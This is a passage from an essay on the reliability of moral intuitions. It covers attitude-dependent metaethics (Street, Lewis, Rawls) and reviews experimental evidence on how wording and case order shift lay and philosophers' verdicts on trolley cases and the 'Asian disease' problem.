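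Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, accepts much of this description and recommends a change of subject for experiments, which could study the arguments philosophers give for their verdicts and how effective those arguments are. He also thinks philosophers should always argue for their verdicts, however strong their intuitions.

Surveys might still help philosophers find their own biases. The experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe imagines a neuroscientist who plants a randomly chosen belief in philosophers' brains. If the philosophers found out, they would surely have a reason to doubt the belief. Herok replies that the belief could still be true, and that we cannot call it an error until we know whether it is. But the Swedish appeal court did not need to know who shot Palme before it discounted his widow's testimony. Philosophers who learnt about the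 neuroscientist should likewise look for other grounds for the belief, and stop relying on it if they find none.

### Machery's case for suspending judgement

Machery, in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), thinks philosophers should suspend judgement about the unusual cases they often rely on. He appeals to experiments in which wording, order or cultural background changed people's verdicts. None of these affects what is true about a case, so he infers that the verdicts are unreliable. Kauppinen's defence of philosophers' skill with cases might exempt trained ethicists, but Horvath thinks the available evidence suggests that such expertise is largely a myth.

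Intuitions about unusual cases may deserve less trust than intuitions about familiar ones. Tersman remarks that we may trust an experienced guide's hunches on the mountain but not in the Australian bush. In ordinary life, a person who shoves a stranger off a bridge almost always means him harm and saves nobody. In the Footbridge case, the shove lacks these features, so people's intuitions about it may be as unreliable as the guide's hunches in the bush.

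The most serious reply to Machery is that his doubts will extend to ordinary judgements. He thinks that people judge invented cases with the same capacity they use in everyday life. If that capacity fails in Footbridge, it is unclear why we should trust it when we judge that a colleague was wrong to break a promise. Horvath adds that even the principle that we should distrust verdicts swayed by irrelevant details may rest on judgements about cases, in which case the challenge would undermine itself. To limit his doubts to unusual cases, Machery needs a non-arbitrary boundary between them and ordinary ones. Horvath suggests identifying the suspect judgements by their role in philosophy, where people typically use invented cases to draw conclusions about what is possible or necessary, which they don't do when they judge a colleague.

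Horvath's suggestion makes the boundary clearer, but a verdict does not become less reliable because somebody uses it in a philosophical argument. How much a case differs from the cases on which people learnt to judge seems more relevant, and that is a matter of degree. The surgeon case is far-fetched, but everyone is familiar with the idea that doctors must not harm their patients. Loop has much less in common with anything people meet in ordinary life. This is a reason to give verdicts less weight as cases become stranger, rather than suspend judgement about all unusual cases. Real decisions can be unusual too. Doctors with too few ventilators in a pandemic must decide whom to treat, even if nothing in their experience has prepared them for the choice.

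## The view that values depend on people's attitudes

A mountain guide's hunches can fail in the Australian bush because the terrain doesn't depend on what the guide thinks. Comparing moral intuitions with such hunches assumes that right and wrong don't depend on us either. If they depend on people's attitudes, that assumption is false, which changes what a moral judgement can be evidence of.

Most attitude-dependent views treat a moral judgement as something between an estimate and a vote. People's estimates of a lake's depth are evidence of the depth but don't affect it, whereas their votes for a mayor settle who wins. A moral judgement reveals attitudes that make moral claims true, and it may be one of those attitudes itself, but the person can still be mistaken. Many of these views are forms of constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains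 that, on constructivist views, an idealised process of deliberation, choice or agreement determines what we ought to do.

The philosopher Sharon Street's best-known argument for such a view starts from evolution. Natural selection made people inclined to value their own survival, their children and those who help them. If moral truths are independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence for these inclinations to match them. A realist could reply that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks biology explains the inclinations better, because people who cared for their children left more descendants whether or not caring for children is good. If values depend on people's attitudes, the match is no coincidence, because the attitudes that evolution shaped help determine what is valuable.

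Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, opposes attitude-dependent views but grants that this argument has some merit. Realists can try to exempt some moral beliefs from it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, draw on Sidgwick to defend objectivity against Street, and argue that their defence also favours impartiality over self-interest. This fits Singer's earlier claim that natural selection has not given us a general love of strangers. Their defence offers little help to a realist who wants to keep the rest of common morality.

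### Whose attitudes count?

Suppose a woman's elderly father can no longer live alone, and 800 of 1,000 strangers judge that she ought to take him into her home rather than move him into a care home. Whether their judgment is evidence of what she ought to do depends on whose attitudes matter.

For Street, the attitudes that matter are the woman's own. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, which says that a consideration is a reason for someone if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" that person's other judgements about reasons. The woman may feel that she must take her father in, but also believe that nobody should give up a career out of guilt and that his comfort matters more than where he lives. If her feeling does not withstand scrutiny from the standpoint of those beliefs, then on Street's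 view she was mistaken about her own reasons.

The strangers' answers may help her predict what she would think after scrutiny, but they don't make anything true about her reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a majority this large occurs 60% of the time when a judgement would survive her scrutiny and 50% of the time when it would not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so if she began 50% confident, she should become about 55% confident. She would learn more from a few people who share her values and have already faced the same choice. The survey would also matter if she already cared what other people think, since their approval would then be one of her reasons.

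Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that values are roughly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. If the group Lewis means by "we" includes the strangers, their answers are evidence of what is valuable. But a disposition may not be apparent in poor conditions, just as a fragile glass can survive a fall onto a thick carpet. Someone who has never nursed a confused parent through the night may give an answer that she would withdraw if she could vividly imagine that experience. Lewis's theory is also about what is valuable, so the woman would still need to work out what she ought to do.

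A dispositional theory has a further problem if people would disagree even in ideal conditions, which Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the recurring problem of nonconvergence. If a value must appeal to all of us, a few dissenters could leave us with hardly any values. If it only has to appeal to a smaller group, values may differ between groups, and the woman has to know which group she belongs to before she can use the survey.

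Some relativists appeal to the attitudes of a society. According to David Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, a relativist must claim that a community's mores can be fundamental norms. It isn't enough that the woman's neighbours would shun her for sending her father away, because anyone can agree that this gives her a reason to keep him at home if she wants to avoid that. The difficulty is that an ethnographer could record a community's mores as facts about it without feeling bound by them.

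To solve this, Velleman proposes that the same fact can guide someone's action when she thinks of it in one way but not in another. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but she gets up only when she realises that it starts now. Similarly, what an outsider sees as "wrong for members of that community" may strike a member simply as wrong. This explains how mores can motivate people who already accept them, but not why someone who has begun to doubt them should go on obeying.

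On this view, the survey comes closest to answering the woman's question if the strangers belong to her society. If they live elsewhere, she learns almost nothing from it. Many people belong to more than one community. If she grew up in a village where children take in their parents and now lives in a city where most people use care homes, equally good surveys of the two places could give her opposite answers.

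### Predicting and expressing

The essay *When do intuitions need to be reliable?* distinguishes two uses of intuitions. Sometimes people use an intuition to predict something, such as whether a stranger is trustworthy or what they would believe after years of thought, and then it makes sense to ask how reliable the intuition is. At other times, they report an intuition to express how compelling they find a claim. Someone who finds it obvious that a statement and its negation cannot both be true is not predicting anything, so the essay calls it a category error to tell her that her intuition is unreliable because she has never visited a world with a different logic.

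A person who says that pushing the man in Footbridge seems wrong may be predicting that Footbridge and Switch differ in some deeper moral way that she cannot yet identify. If so, Singer's and Greene's debunking arguments apply, because an intuition caused by a reaction to physical contact would be a poor guide to whether such a difference exists.

Alternatively, she may find it compelling that one must not push the man even if there is no deeper difference. The essay accepts that this claim does not need a reliable intuition behind it, but expresses little sympathy for it because no deeper reason supports it. It expresses much more sympathy for the Pareto principle, that an option is better overall if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, and accepts this without further justification. But people who feel as sure about Footbridge can say that their verdict needs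 no further justification either. Calling both claims expressions of attitudes does not explain why only one of them needs a deeper reason.

Finally, she may mean that the verdict is one of several judgements that fit together and she expects to keep in reflective equilibrium. This is partly a prediction about herself, and the judgements of people who have reflected for longer may help her test it. If she is only expressing what she finds compelling now, a survey finding that 40% of people would push does not contradict her, though it may prompt her to think again.

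The distinction protects realists less because, according to the essay, they suppose that expressing how compelling a moral claim seems means using that impression as a guide to the moral truth. They therefore still have to ask whether the guide is reliable. If values depend on people's attitudes, evolution could have produced the aversion to pushing without discrediting it. But Singer's argument can still work on this view as an appeal to the person's own attitudes. Someone who learns that physical contact explains her verdict, but believes that physical contact doesn't matter morally, has found a conflict among her own judgements. By Street's standard, that could be enough to defeat the verdict.

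### Rawls's study of moral conceptions

Researchers can study people's moral judgements without deciding what, if anything, makes them true. Rawls proposed doing so in *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975), which *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* (Mikhail, 2011) quotes at length. Rawls asks the moral theorist to act as an observer and look for principles that match other people's considered judgements and general convictions in reflective equilibrium. She may also study herself, but she must separate describing her own moral conception, which is psychology, from applying it to a real problem, when she may regard it as the correct theory of right and wrong.

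Rawls suggested starting this study with the main conceptions in the philosophical tradition rather than with a survey, though a survey could supply data. He thought that people probably hold different conceptions, whose structure is hard to make out. He was also more interested in what people would accept in wide reflective equilibrium, after they had considered other plausible conceptions and the arguments for them. Reaching wide equilibrium may radically change what a person believes, whereas narrow reflective equilibrium mostly tidies it up. Ideally, the theorist would find whatever conception, or conceptions, would survive rational consideration of every feasible alternative, though Rawls admitted that nobody can do this.

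The result would be a claim about what certain people would accept on reflection. A realist could agree with the claim and still think that all those people are wrong. Rawls's 1980 lectures describe a view that doesn't separate what is right from what people would agree to. On this view, there are no moral facts to discover apart from a procedure in which people represented as free and equal agree on principles of justice. Rawls preferred to call the resulting principles "most reasonable for us" rather than true. Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, nevertheless reads the lectures as involving moral truths that depend on what people would agree to, but points out that Rawls was explaining this view, not defending it.

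### Singer's charge of subjectivism

Singer thought Rawls's method already made moral truth depend on attitudes. In *Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium* (1974), he argued that if a theory is valid because it fits someone's considered judgements, its validity depends on whose judgements they are. Two people from different societies might start from different judgements and reach different theories. Singer concluded that neither of them could then be called mistaken, in a passage that Weissbord quotes in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*.

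Weissbord replies that Singer overlooks the original position, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. Since nobody can tailor the principles to suit herself, people from different societies should choose much the same ones. But Rawls allowed us to change the description of the original position if it yields principles that conflict with our considered judgements, so two societies with different judgements might adopt different descriptions. Hare's complaint that Rawls tailored the whole structure to fit his own intuitions seems fair on this point.

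Schmidt gives a better reply in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, which is that reflective equilibrium tests whether a belief is justified, not whether it is true. Two detectives who have interviewed different witnesses may be justified in suspecting different people, although only one person committed the crime. Similarly, two people in reflective equilibrium could both be justified even though one of them is wrong. According to Schmidt, most defenders of the method accept this, and Rawls allowed that convergence between people might be a sign of moral truth.

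This answers Singer's charge against the method, but realists face a harder question. The detectives' witnesses saw something of the crime, and realists need a reason to think our starting judgements are similarly connected to moral truth. The philosopher Richard Brandt doubted that a firm moral conviction deserves any more credence than a fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. Schmidt's version of the method gives our existing beliefs weak initial credibility, which Brandt would deny them.

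Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for seeking coherence. People who have to run a society together cannot act on two conflicting intuitions, so they need principles that they can state and apply consistently. Someone who regards intuitions as observations of an independent moral reality can keep both and trust that an explanation will turn up. To answer the charge of subjectivism, Dworkin assumed that the people running the society would hold their convictions sincerely and would condemn political systems that violated the deepest of them. Weissbord objects that this shows only that they are sincere, as are people who think they are observing an independent moral reality. Dworkin's argument explains why a community would want coherent principles, but a community that has them may still be unjust.

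Street can accept much of what Singer meant as a criticism. If two people's values differ deeply enough, they may have different reasons without either being mistaken. Each can still be wrong about what follows from their own values.

### Can a whole society be wrong?

Realists object that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it. If a society's current attitudes determined which moral claims were true there, a lone abolitionist in a slave-owning society would have been mistaken about slavery, and her neighbours could not have corrected their views by listening to her.

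Defenders of attitude-dependent views usually answer by appealing to idealised attitudes. Lewis denied that his theory makes whatever we think about value automatically true. People may value something only because they do not know what it involves, and many slave owners might have stopped valuing slavery if they had fully imagined being enslaved. A whole society can then be wrong in the sense that its members would reject their present values under better conditions, and the abolitionist may have been the only one who saw that the others would have come to reject slavery.

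This answer depends on what people would in fact think. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer and whose other attitudes all fit this aim. More information would only make him better at causing suffering. Street accepts that such a person would have no reason of his own to stop, though the rest of us would have strong reasons to stop him. Lewis faced a similar problem. He denied that his theory implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

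One could rule out Caligula's values by idealising more. In the procedure that Rawls described in 1980, people reason as free and equal persons, so nobody could defend a principle by saying that he enjoys other people's pain. But this builds a moral ideal into the procedure, and Caligula can ask why he should care what people would agree to under it. Christine Korsgaard tries to show that anyone who acts for reasons, including Caligula, is already committed to valuing humanity. If that argument fails, one has to choose between conditions that assume some morality and conditions that may leave Caligula's values unchanged.

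David Enoch asks why defenders of these views should idealise at all. Realists can say that calm and well-informed people are better at detecting moral truth, but that explanation is not open to someone who thinks that attitudes create values. Street answers that people usually want to act on accurate information and avoid contradicting themselves, so their own attitudes support some idealisation. This justifies only as much idealisation as the person herself would accept.

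Sepielli's objection would remain even if everyone's attitudes converged. He finds it weird that whether it is wrong for one person to assault another should depend fundamentally on what somebody in another time and place thinks. A defender can reply that the reason not to assault someone is what it does to the victim, and that attitudes only explain why this counts as a reason. This reply makes the view less strange, since a decent person need never think about her attitudes when she sees someone in pain. But a realist believes that the pain would matter even if nobody would care about it, however long they reflected.

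Idealisation also makes surveys less informative. The more the ideal conditions differ from those in which people answered a survey, the less their answers reveal about what they would think under ideal conditions. Members of a citizens' panel who have heard evidence and objections are a little closer to those conditions, but nobody has observed a person who has considered every argument. Some proposals for value learning face the same difficulty because they aim at idealised values.

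## How far answers change with wording and order, among the public and among ethicists

The same person may give a different verdict on a story if a researcher rewords it or puts a different story before it. A change caused by rewording that leaves the facts the same is a framing effect, and a change caused by the order of cases is an order effect. A realist will say that anyone whose verdict changes with the wording must be wrong under at least one of the descriptions. Someone who thinks that values depend on attitudes has a similar problem, since a reaction to the word "kill" may hide what the respondent really cares about. Intuitions therefore need to be fairly stable on any view that gives them weight.

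### Changing the words and the order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, varied the wording of dilemmas in which one group or another would die. More people agreed with turning the trolley in Switch when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one, although everyone knew that one person would die and five would live. But the effects of wording and order "were not always large nor did they always appear".

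Some changes of wording hardly matter. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong asked online respondents to judge the acts in 15 stories, using the word "wrong" for some respondents and "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy" for others. Respondents were slightly more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, which is reasonable because the words differ in meaning.

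The order of cases can matter more. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton 2014) reports an experiment in which Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello presented Switch and Footbridge in both orders. When Switch came first, 94% called it acceptable to turn the trolley, but only 78% did so after reading Footbridge. The share who thought the bystander was obliged to turn it fell from 34% to 11%. Condemning the push in Footbridge seems to make people warier of turning the trolley in Switch. Reading Switch first made little difference to verdicts on Footbridge, where 46% found the push acceptable, compared with 48% of those who read Footbridge first.

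Answers about Loop are even more sensitive to order. In another experiment that Demaree-Cotton reviews, Liao, Wiegmann, Alexander and Vong showed people either Switch or Footbridge before Loop. Among those who read Footbridge first, 56% disagreed that the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop, compared with 34% of those who read Switch first. Thomson presented Loop as a variation on Switch, the comparison that favours her verdict.

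### How many people change their verdicts

Many experiments ask for a rating instead of a yes or no, and report how far the average moved. This doesn't show how many people changed their minds about whether the act is wrong. If everyone rates an act 7 out of 7 for wrongness under one description and 5 under another, the average drops by two points, but everyone still thinks the act is wrong. If a new wording leads ten people to switch from "permissible" to "wrong" and ten others to switch the other way, the average may stay the same although 20 people have changed their minds.

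Demaree-Cotton therefore tried to estimate how many verdicts depend on the frame. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, in which a man selling a car lies about a known defect to a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend, depending on the version. When the stranger version came first, 88% of respondents rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, Demaree-Cotton infers that there is a 22% chance that a randomly chosen respondent would have answered differently in the other order.

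She repeated this calculation for 30 statistically significant effects of order or wording, and found that on average 80% of people would have given the same verdict either way. The figures ranged from 60% to 96%, and the lowest came from an experiment with only 25 people in each order.

Her method assumes that a frame pushes everyone in the same direction. If it pushes some people the other way, their changes cancel out and the calculation misses them. The true number of changed verdicts could therefore be higher than she estimates. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of people who accept a claim under each of two frames. The share who would change their verdict is then

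- at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and
- at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller.

In Switch, 94% of people found turning the trolley acceptable with one order of cases and 78% with the other, so between 16% and 28% would change their verdict if the order changed. For Loop, the range is 22% to 90%. The experiment therefore shows that the order of cases changes a substantial number of verdicts, but not exactly how many.

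Researchers can estimate more precisely how many people a framing effect influences by showing the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), because they thought comparing separate groups could not show how many people are affected. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgements.

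People also change their answers when the wording and order stay almost exactly the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. About a week later, the same people judged the dilemmas again in the same order, with only the characters' names changed. Respondents changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse. Slightly more than half of the respondents crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma. Some may have thought of a good reason to change their minds, but anyone who uses a single answer as evidence of a person's view should expect some of this drift. Comparisons between groups mostly don't show it, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

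### The "Asian disease" problem

The best-known framing experiment is one that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They told people that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between these two programmes:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

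A second group chose between the same programmes in different words:

- Under Programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under Programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

Both groups had the same choice between a safe option and a gamble, but the first group's question was about saving lives and the second's was about deaths. In the first group, 72% favoured the safe option, compared with only 22% in the second, where most people preferred the gamble.

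The meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pools 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on how moral judgments change when the wording stresses good or bad outcomes. When separate groups read the two wordings, their average judgments differed by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of this size (Cohen's *d* = 0.50) medium.

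This figure is probably too high. Small experiments with weak effects were missing from the published literature, and suspiciously many results only just reached statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to estimate what the missing studies would have found, the effect dropped to 0.22, small but still clearly above zero.

To convert these figures into approval rates, suppose that people's attitudes to an act follow a bell curve and that people approve of the act if their attitude is above a certain threshold. A shift of 0.50 then changes the share who approve by at most about 20 percentage points, and a shift of 0.22 by at most about 9. The change is largest when people are evenly divided. If 90% approve under the more favourable wording, a shift of 0.22 means that about 86% still approve under the other.

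The meta-analysis is mainly evidence about one kind of case, since about 85% of its effects came from the disease problem or a variation on it. The original problem produced somewhat larger effects than the other scenarios (0.55 against 0.46). It asks which programme people favour, and Demaree-Cotton left it out of her review because favouring an option is not the same as judging it morally right. McDonald and colleagues treat the choice as a moral judgement, which is reasonable when other people's lives are at stake. But it is better evidence of how people weigh risks to lives than of whether they think a bystander may kill one person to save five.

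### Are philosophers steadier?

In a 2012 study using pairs of moral cases, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found no sign that, over all the pairs, order affected philosophers' judgements less than other people's. They were testing the expertise defence, which holds that these results should not worry philosophers much because trained people judge cases better than the public. They showed the pairs in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, someone either snatches a life vest from a drowning person or fails to offer that person his own. The share who rated the two acts as equally bad differed between orders by 11 percentage points among non-academics, 19 among other academics, 13 among philosophers and 21 among philosophers with a PhD in ethics.

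The order of cases also affected some philosophers' principles. After judging the cases, the philosophers said whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them, as the doctrine of double effect implies. Of those who had read the side-effect cases first, 62% said it was, compared with 46% of those who had read them second.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly, or only some of them may have been experts on these cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to address both objections in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They asked half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were described differently, and didn't let them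 answer until 15 seconds after they had finished reading. These respondents took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case.

Everyone rated Switch and either Footbridge or a version in which the bystander drops the man through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Footbridge changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The share of people who gave Switch and Footbridge the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when it came second.

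Neither philosophical training nor the delay detectably changed the order effects, although the sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference. People who had to wait were less likely to rate the two cases the same, but order affected them about as much as everyone else. It also affected philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem or said they had already held a stable opinion about it. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. These results give no support to the idea that specialising in ethics reduces order effects, though the sample included too few specialists (99) to show that it increases them.

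Respondents also judged two versions of the disease problem, one about a nuclear accident. Philosophers were as sensitive to the wording as other academics. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when they first read about people dying, and 32% when they first read about people being saved.

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that this pattern may be rational. People may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the safe option is better under the first description than under the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that wording should then have affected answers to the second problem each person read in the same way as answers to the first, but people's second answers moved towards their first. They also expect experts on framing to know that the numbers are meant to be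 exact.

Order effects on Switch may be more defensible. Someone who reads Footbridge first may notice that turning the trolley also kills an innocent man, and reasonably become less sure about Switch. Someone who rates Switch first has not yet had that thought. Thomson changed her mind about Switch after comparing it with another case. But if people are learning from the first case, the order should stop mattering once they have read both. The 2012 result on double effect suggests that it still mattered to philosophers. In 2015, however, order made almost no difference, as 59% accepted the principle when Switch came first and 62% when it came second. The evidence that order has a lasting influence on philosophers' principles is therefore weak.

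Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested for another possible bias, in which people's answers depend on whether the person in the story is "you" or someone else. They used a story by Bernard Williams in which a traveller in South America finds a captain about to execute 20 villagers. If the traveller shoots one, the captain will release the other 19. For some respondents the traveller was "you", and for others he was Jim. Tobia and colleagues also gave philosophers a version of Switch in which the bystander was either "you" or John, and compared the philosophers' answers with those of students in an earlier experiment.

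| Question and frames | Comparison group | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble: "die" / "saved" (Schwitzgebel and Cushman) | 83% / 43% (other academics) | 79% / 32% |
| Obliged to shoot the villager: "you" / "Jim" (Tobia and colleagues) | 19% / 53% (students) | 36% / 9% |
| May turn the trolley: "you" / "John" (Tobia and colleagues) | 65% / 90% (students) | 89% / 64% |

Philosophers seemed to be as biased as students, but in the opposite direction. Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a bias, because respondents know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and motives and abilities may be morally relevant. Tobia and colleagues answer that anyone who defends philosophers this way must show that philosophers believe their own motives are better than other people's, and that this belief is correct.

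The disputed effect may not exist. The samples were small, with 62 philosophers judging the first story and 49 the second. In a larger study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later found the effect in neither ethicists nor lay respondents. They also mention another failed attempt to reproduce it.

Horvath and Wiegmann tested five biases. The first test used the shark story, in which Carl can save five swimmers by making a noise that will attract the shark towards him, but a fisherman is swimming in its path. Respondents said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise, with the result worded either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed". The second test used the wording of the disease problem. The others concerned mental accounting (treating equal costs differently because of how one categorises them), the difference between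 "you" and a named person, and the decoy effect, in which adding an irrelevant option changes people's preference between the original ones.

| Bias | Lay respondents | Ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Saving or killing, in the shark story | Clear effect | No significant effect |
| Saving or dying, in the disease problem | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Mental accounting | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
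| "You" or a named person | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Decoy | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |

The framing effects were smaller on average for ethicists than for lay respondents, but this overall difference was not statistically significant. Ethicists did significantly better on the shark story and the disease problem. Wiegmann accepts that only the advantage on the disease problem would remain significant after a correction for testing several effects at once.

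It is unclear why ethicists had an advantage on the disease problem here but not in 2015. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other people who had graduate degrees, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with the general public, so general education might explain the advantage. However, the meta-analysis found no significant difference between students and other people. Bauer (2026) announced in July that Ivar Hannikainen and Joshua Knobe were recruiting for another comparison of philosophers' and non-philosophers' intuitions.

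These results count against the claim that ethicists' training lets them ignore the experiments. Ethicists may be less affected than the public by some wordings, but nobody knew in advance which ones, and there is no good evidence that they are less affected by order. Kauppinen could still say that ethicists judge more carefully when they know what theoretical question a case is meant to answer. The 2015 experiment is some evidence against this, because most of the philosophers knew the trolley problem and probably had a good idea of what was at issue.

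### Which verdicts hold steady

In these experiments, judgments about Switch and Loop are unstable, while judgments about Footbridge are much steadier. When people rated the same cases twice, a week apart, 10% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale on Footbridge, 8% on the surgeon case, and 20% on the least stable dilemma.

People can disagree about a case even when each person's verdict is stable. In Cosker-Rowland's samples, around 40% of people thought that the bystander may push the man in Footbridge, but order hardly affects people's answers to this case and few reverse their own verdict after a week. By contrast, a large majority approve of turning the trolley in Switch, but many of them would hesitate if they had just read about the push.

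This is awkward for Singer, who wants to discard the usual verdict on Footbridge and keep the judgement that one death is better than five. If instability were the main reason to distrust an intuition, we would have more reason to distrust the common verdict on Switch, which agrees with his view, than the one on Footbridge. He can reply that he objects to what causes the Footbridge verdict, and that a reaction evolution built into us might be very stable.

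Demaree-Cotton expects everyday moral judgements to be steadier than those about dilemmas. Research outside ethics has found that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes, such as those about abortion, and philosophers often choose cases because the answer isn't obvious. Russ Shafer-Landau is surely right that no change of wording would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child deliberately. But it's less clear that judgements about dilemmas are unusually unstable in general. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people rate dilemmas twice, a week apart, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. This was similar to the results of other questionnaires about moral judgements and general moral statements.

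### Do intuitions need independent confirmation?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on several of these studies, thinks that framing effects undermine moral intuitionism. This is the view that some moral intuitions are justified without support from any other belief. Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument in roughly these steps:

1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can confirm them by inference from other beliefs.
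2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Framing effects sway people's moral intuitions in a wide range of circumstances.
4. We should be aware of this.
5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified without such confirmation.

The conclusion allows that intuitions have some value. Someone whose intuition is that the push in Footbridge is wrong may still be justified in believing so, but she needs a reason beyond that intuition, such as a principle she has grounds to accept.

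Demaree-Cotton replies to the second step. We sometimes misperceive things, but we don't need an argument every time we believe what we see. Framing effects make an intuition unreliable only if they are likely enough to determine it. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests that a belief isn't justified if we should think it has a 45% chance of being false. In her review, Demaree-Cotton estimates that a frame has, on average, about a 20% chance of determining a verdict, even among judgements that researchers have shown to be vulnerable to framing. She thinks this is low enough for an intuition to have some initial justification, which other evidence may defeat.

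McDonald and colleagues object that the difference between two groups' answers does not give the chance that a frame determines a particular person's verdict, since some people may be much more susceptible to framing than others. Demaree-Cotton had considered a similar possibility, that a fifth of people follow the frame every time and the rest never do. Each of us would then have a one in five chance of being someone whose intuitions are worth very little. She suspects the truth is somewhere between this and everyone being equally susceptible.

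There is also a gap between stability and reliability. If 80% of people would give the same verdict under either wording, it does not follow that 80% are right, because people can be consistently wrong. What framing effects do give us is an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a fraction *f* of people would change their verdict with the frame, and half of all respondents see each frame. Everyone who follows the frame is right under one description and wrong under the other, so

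greatest possible accuracy = 1 − *f*/2.

With *f* at 20%, up to 90% of verdicts could be correct. If people judged both wrong and permissible acts with that accuracy, a verdict that an act is wrong would have a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 10, or 9. Even with *f* at 40%, the largest figure in Demaree-Cotton's review, the ratio could be as high as 4. So intuitions could still be good evidence despite framing effects of this size. Whether they are depends on how often the verdicts that don't change with framing are right, which framing experiments cannot measure.

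McDonald and colleagues think how much unreliability we can tolerate depends on what is at stake. A mistake about an imaginary trolley harms nobody, but mistakes about real moral questions can break up families or deepen political divisions, so even a small chance of error may be a reason to look for confirmation. This seems right, but it applies to any belief when something important depends on it, including beliefs people infer from principles.

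Demaree-Cotton has the stronger argument about the second step, because the evidence does not show that intuitions in general are too unreliable to justify anything by themselves. But this matters less to people who use reflective equilibrium, because they look for confirmation of their intuitions anyway. Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion is a more serious problem for those who, like Ross, think our main moral convictions need no proof. The experiments, however, mostly concern hard cases rather than the convictions Ross had in mind, such as that we should keep our promises.

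Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, questions whether framing effects show that intuitions are unstable. Psychologists once claimed that trivial surroundings, such as a dirty desk, could change people's moral judgements. Many of those findings have failed to replicate, but framing effects have held up well. Knobe suggests that people have several steady intuitions that contradict one another. He finds the safe option right when he reads about saving lives and the gamble right when he reads about deaths, yet he is sure that the right answer cannot depend on the description. He can have all three intuitions at once, much as a visual illusion persists after someone has measured the lines.

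Even if Knobe is right, at least one of the three intuitions is false, so his view doesn't show that they are reliable. But averaging the answers to the two wordings would then make less sense, because people would be drawn to both answers without having decided between them, rather than holding one opinion that each answer measures with some noise. The third intuition, that the description cannot matter, gives them a reason to reconsider their answers.

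### Giving people a second look

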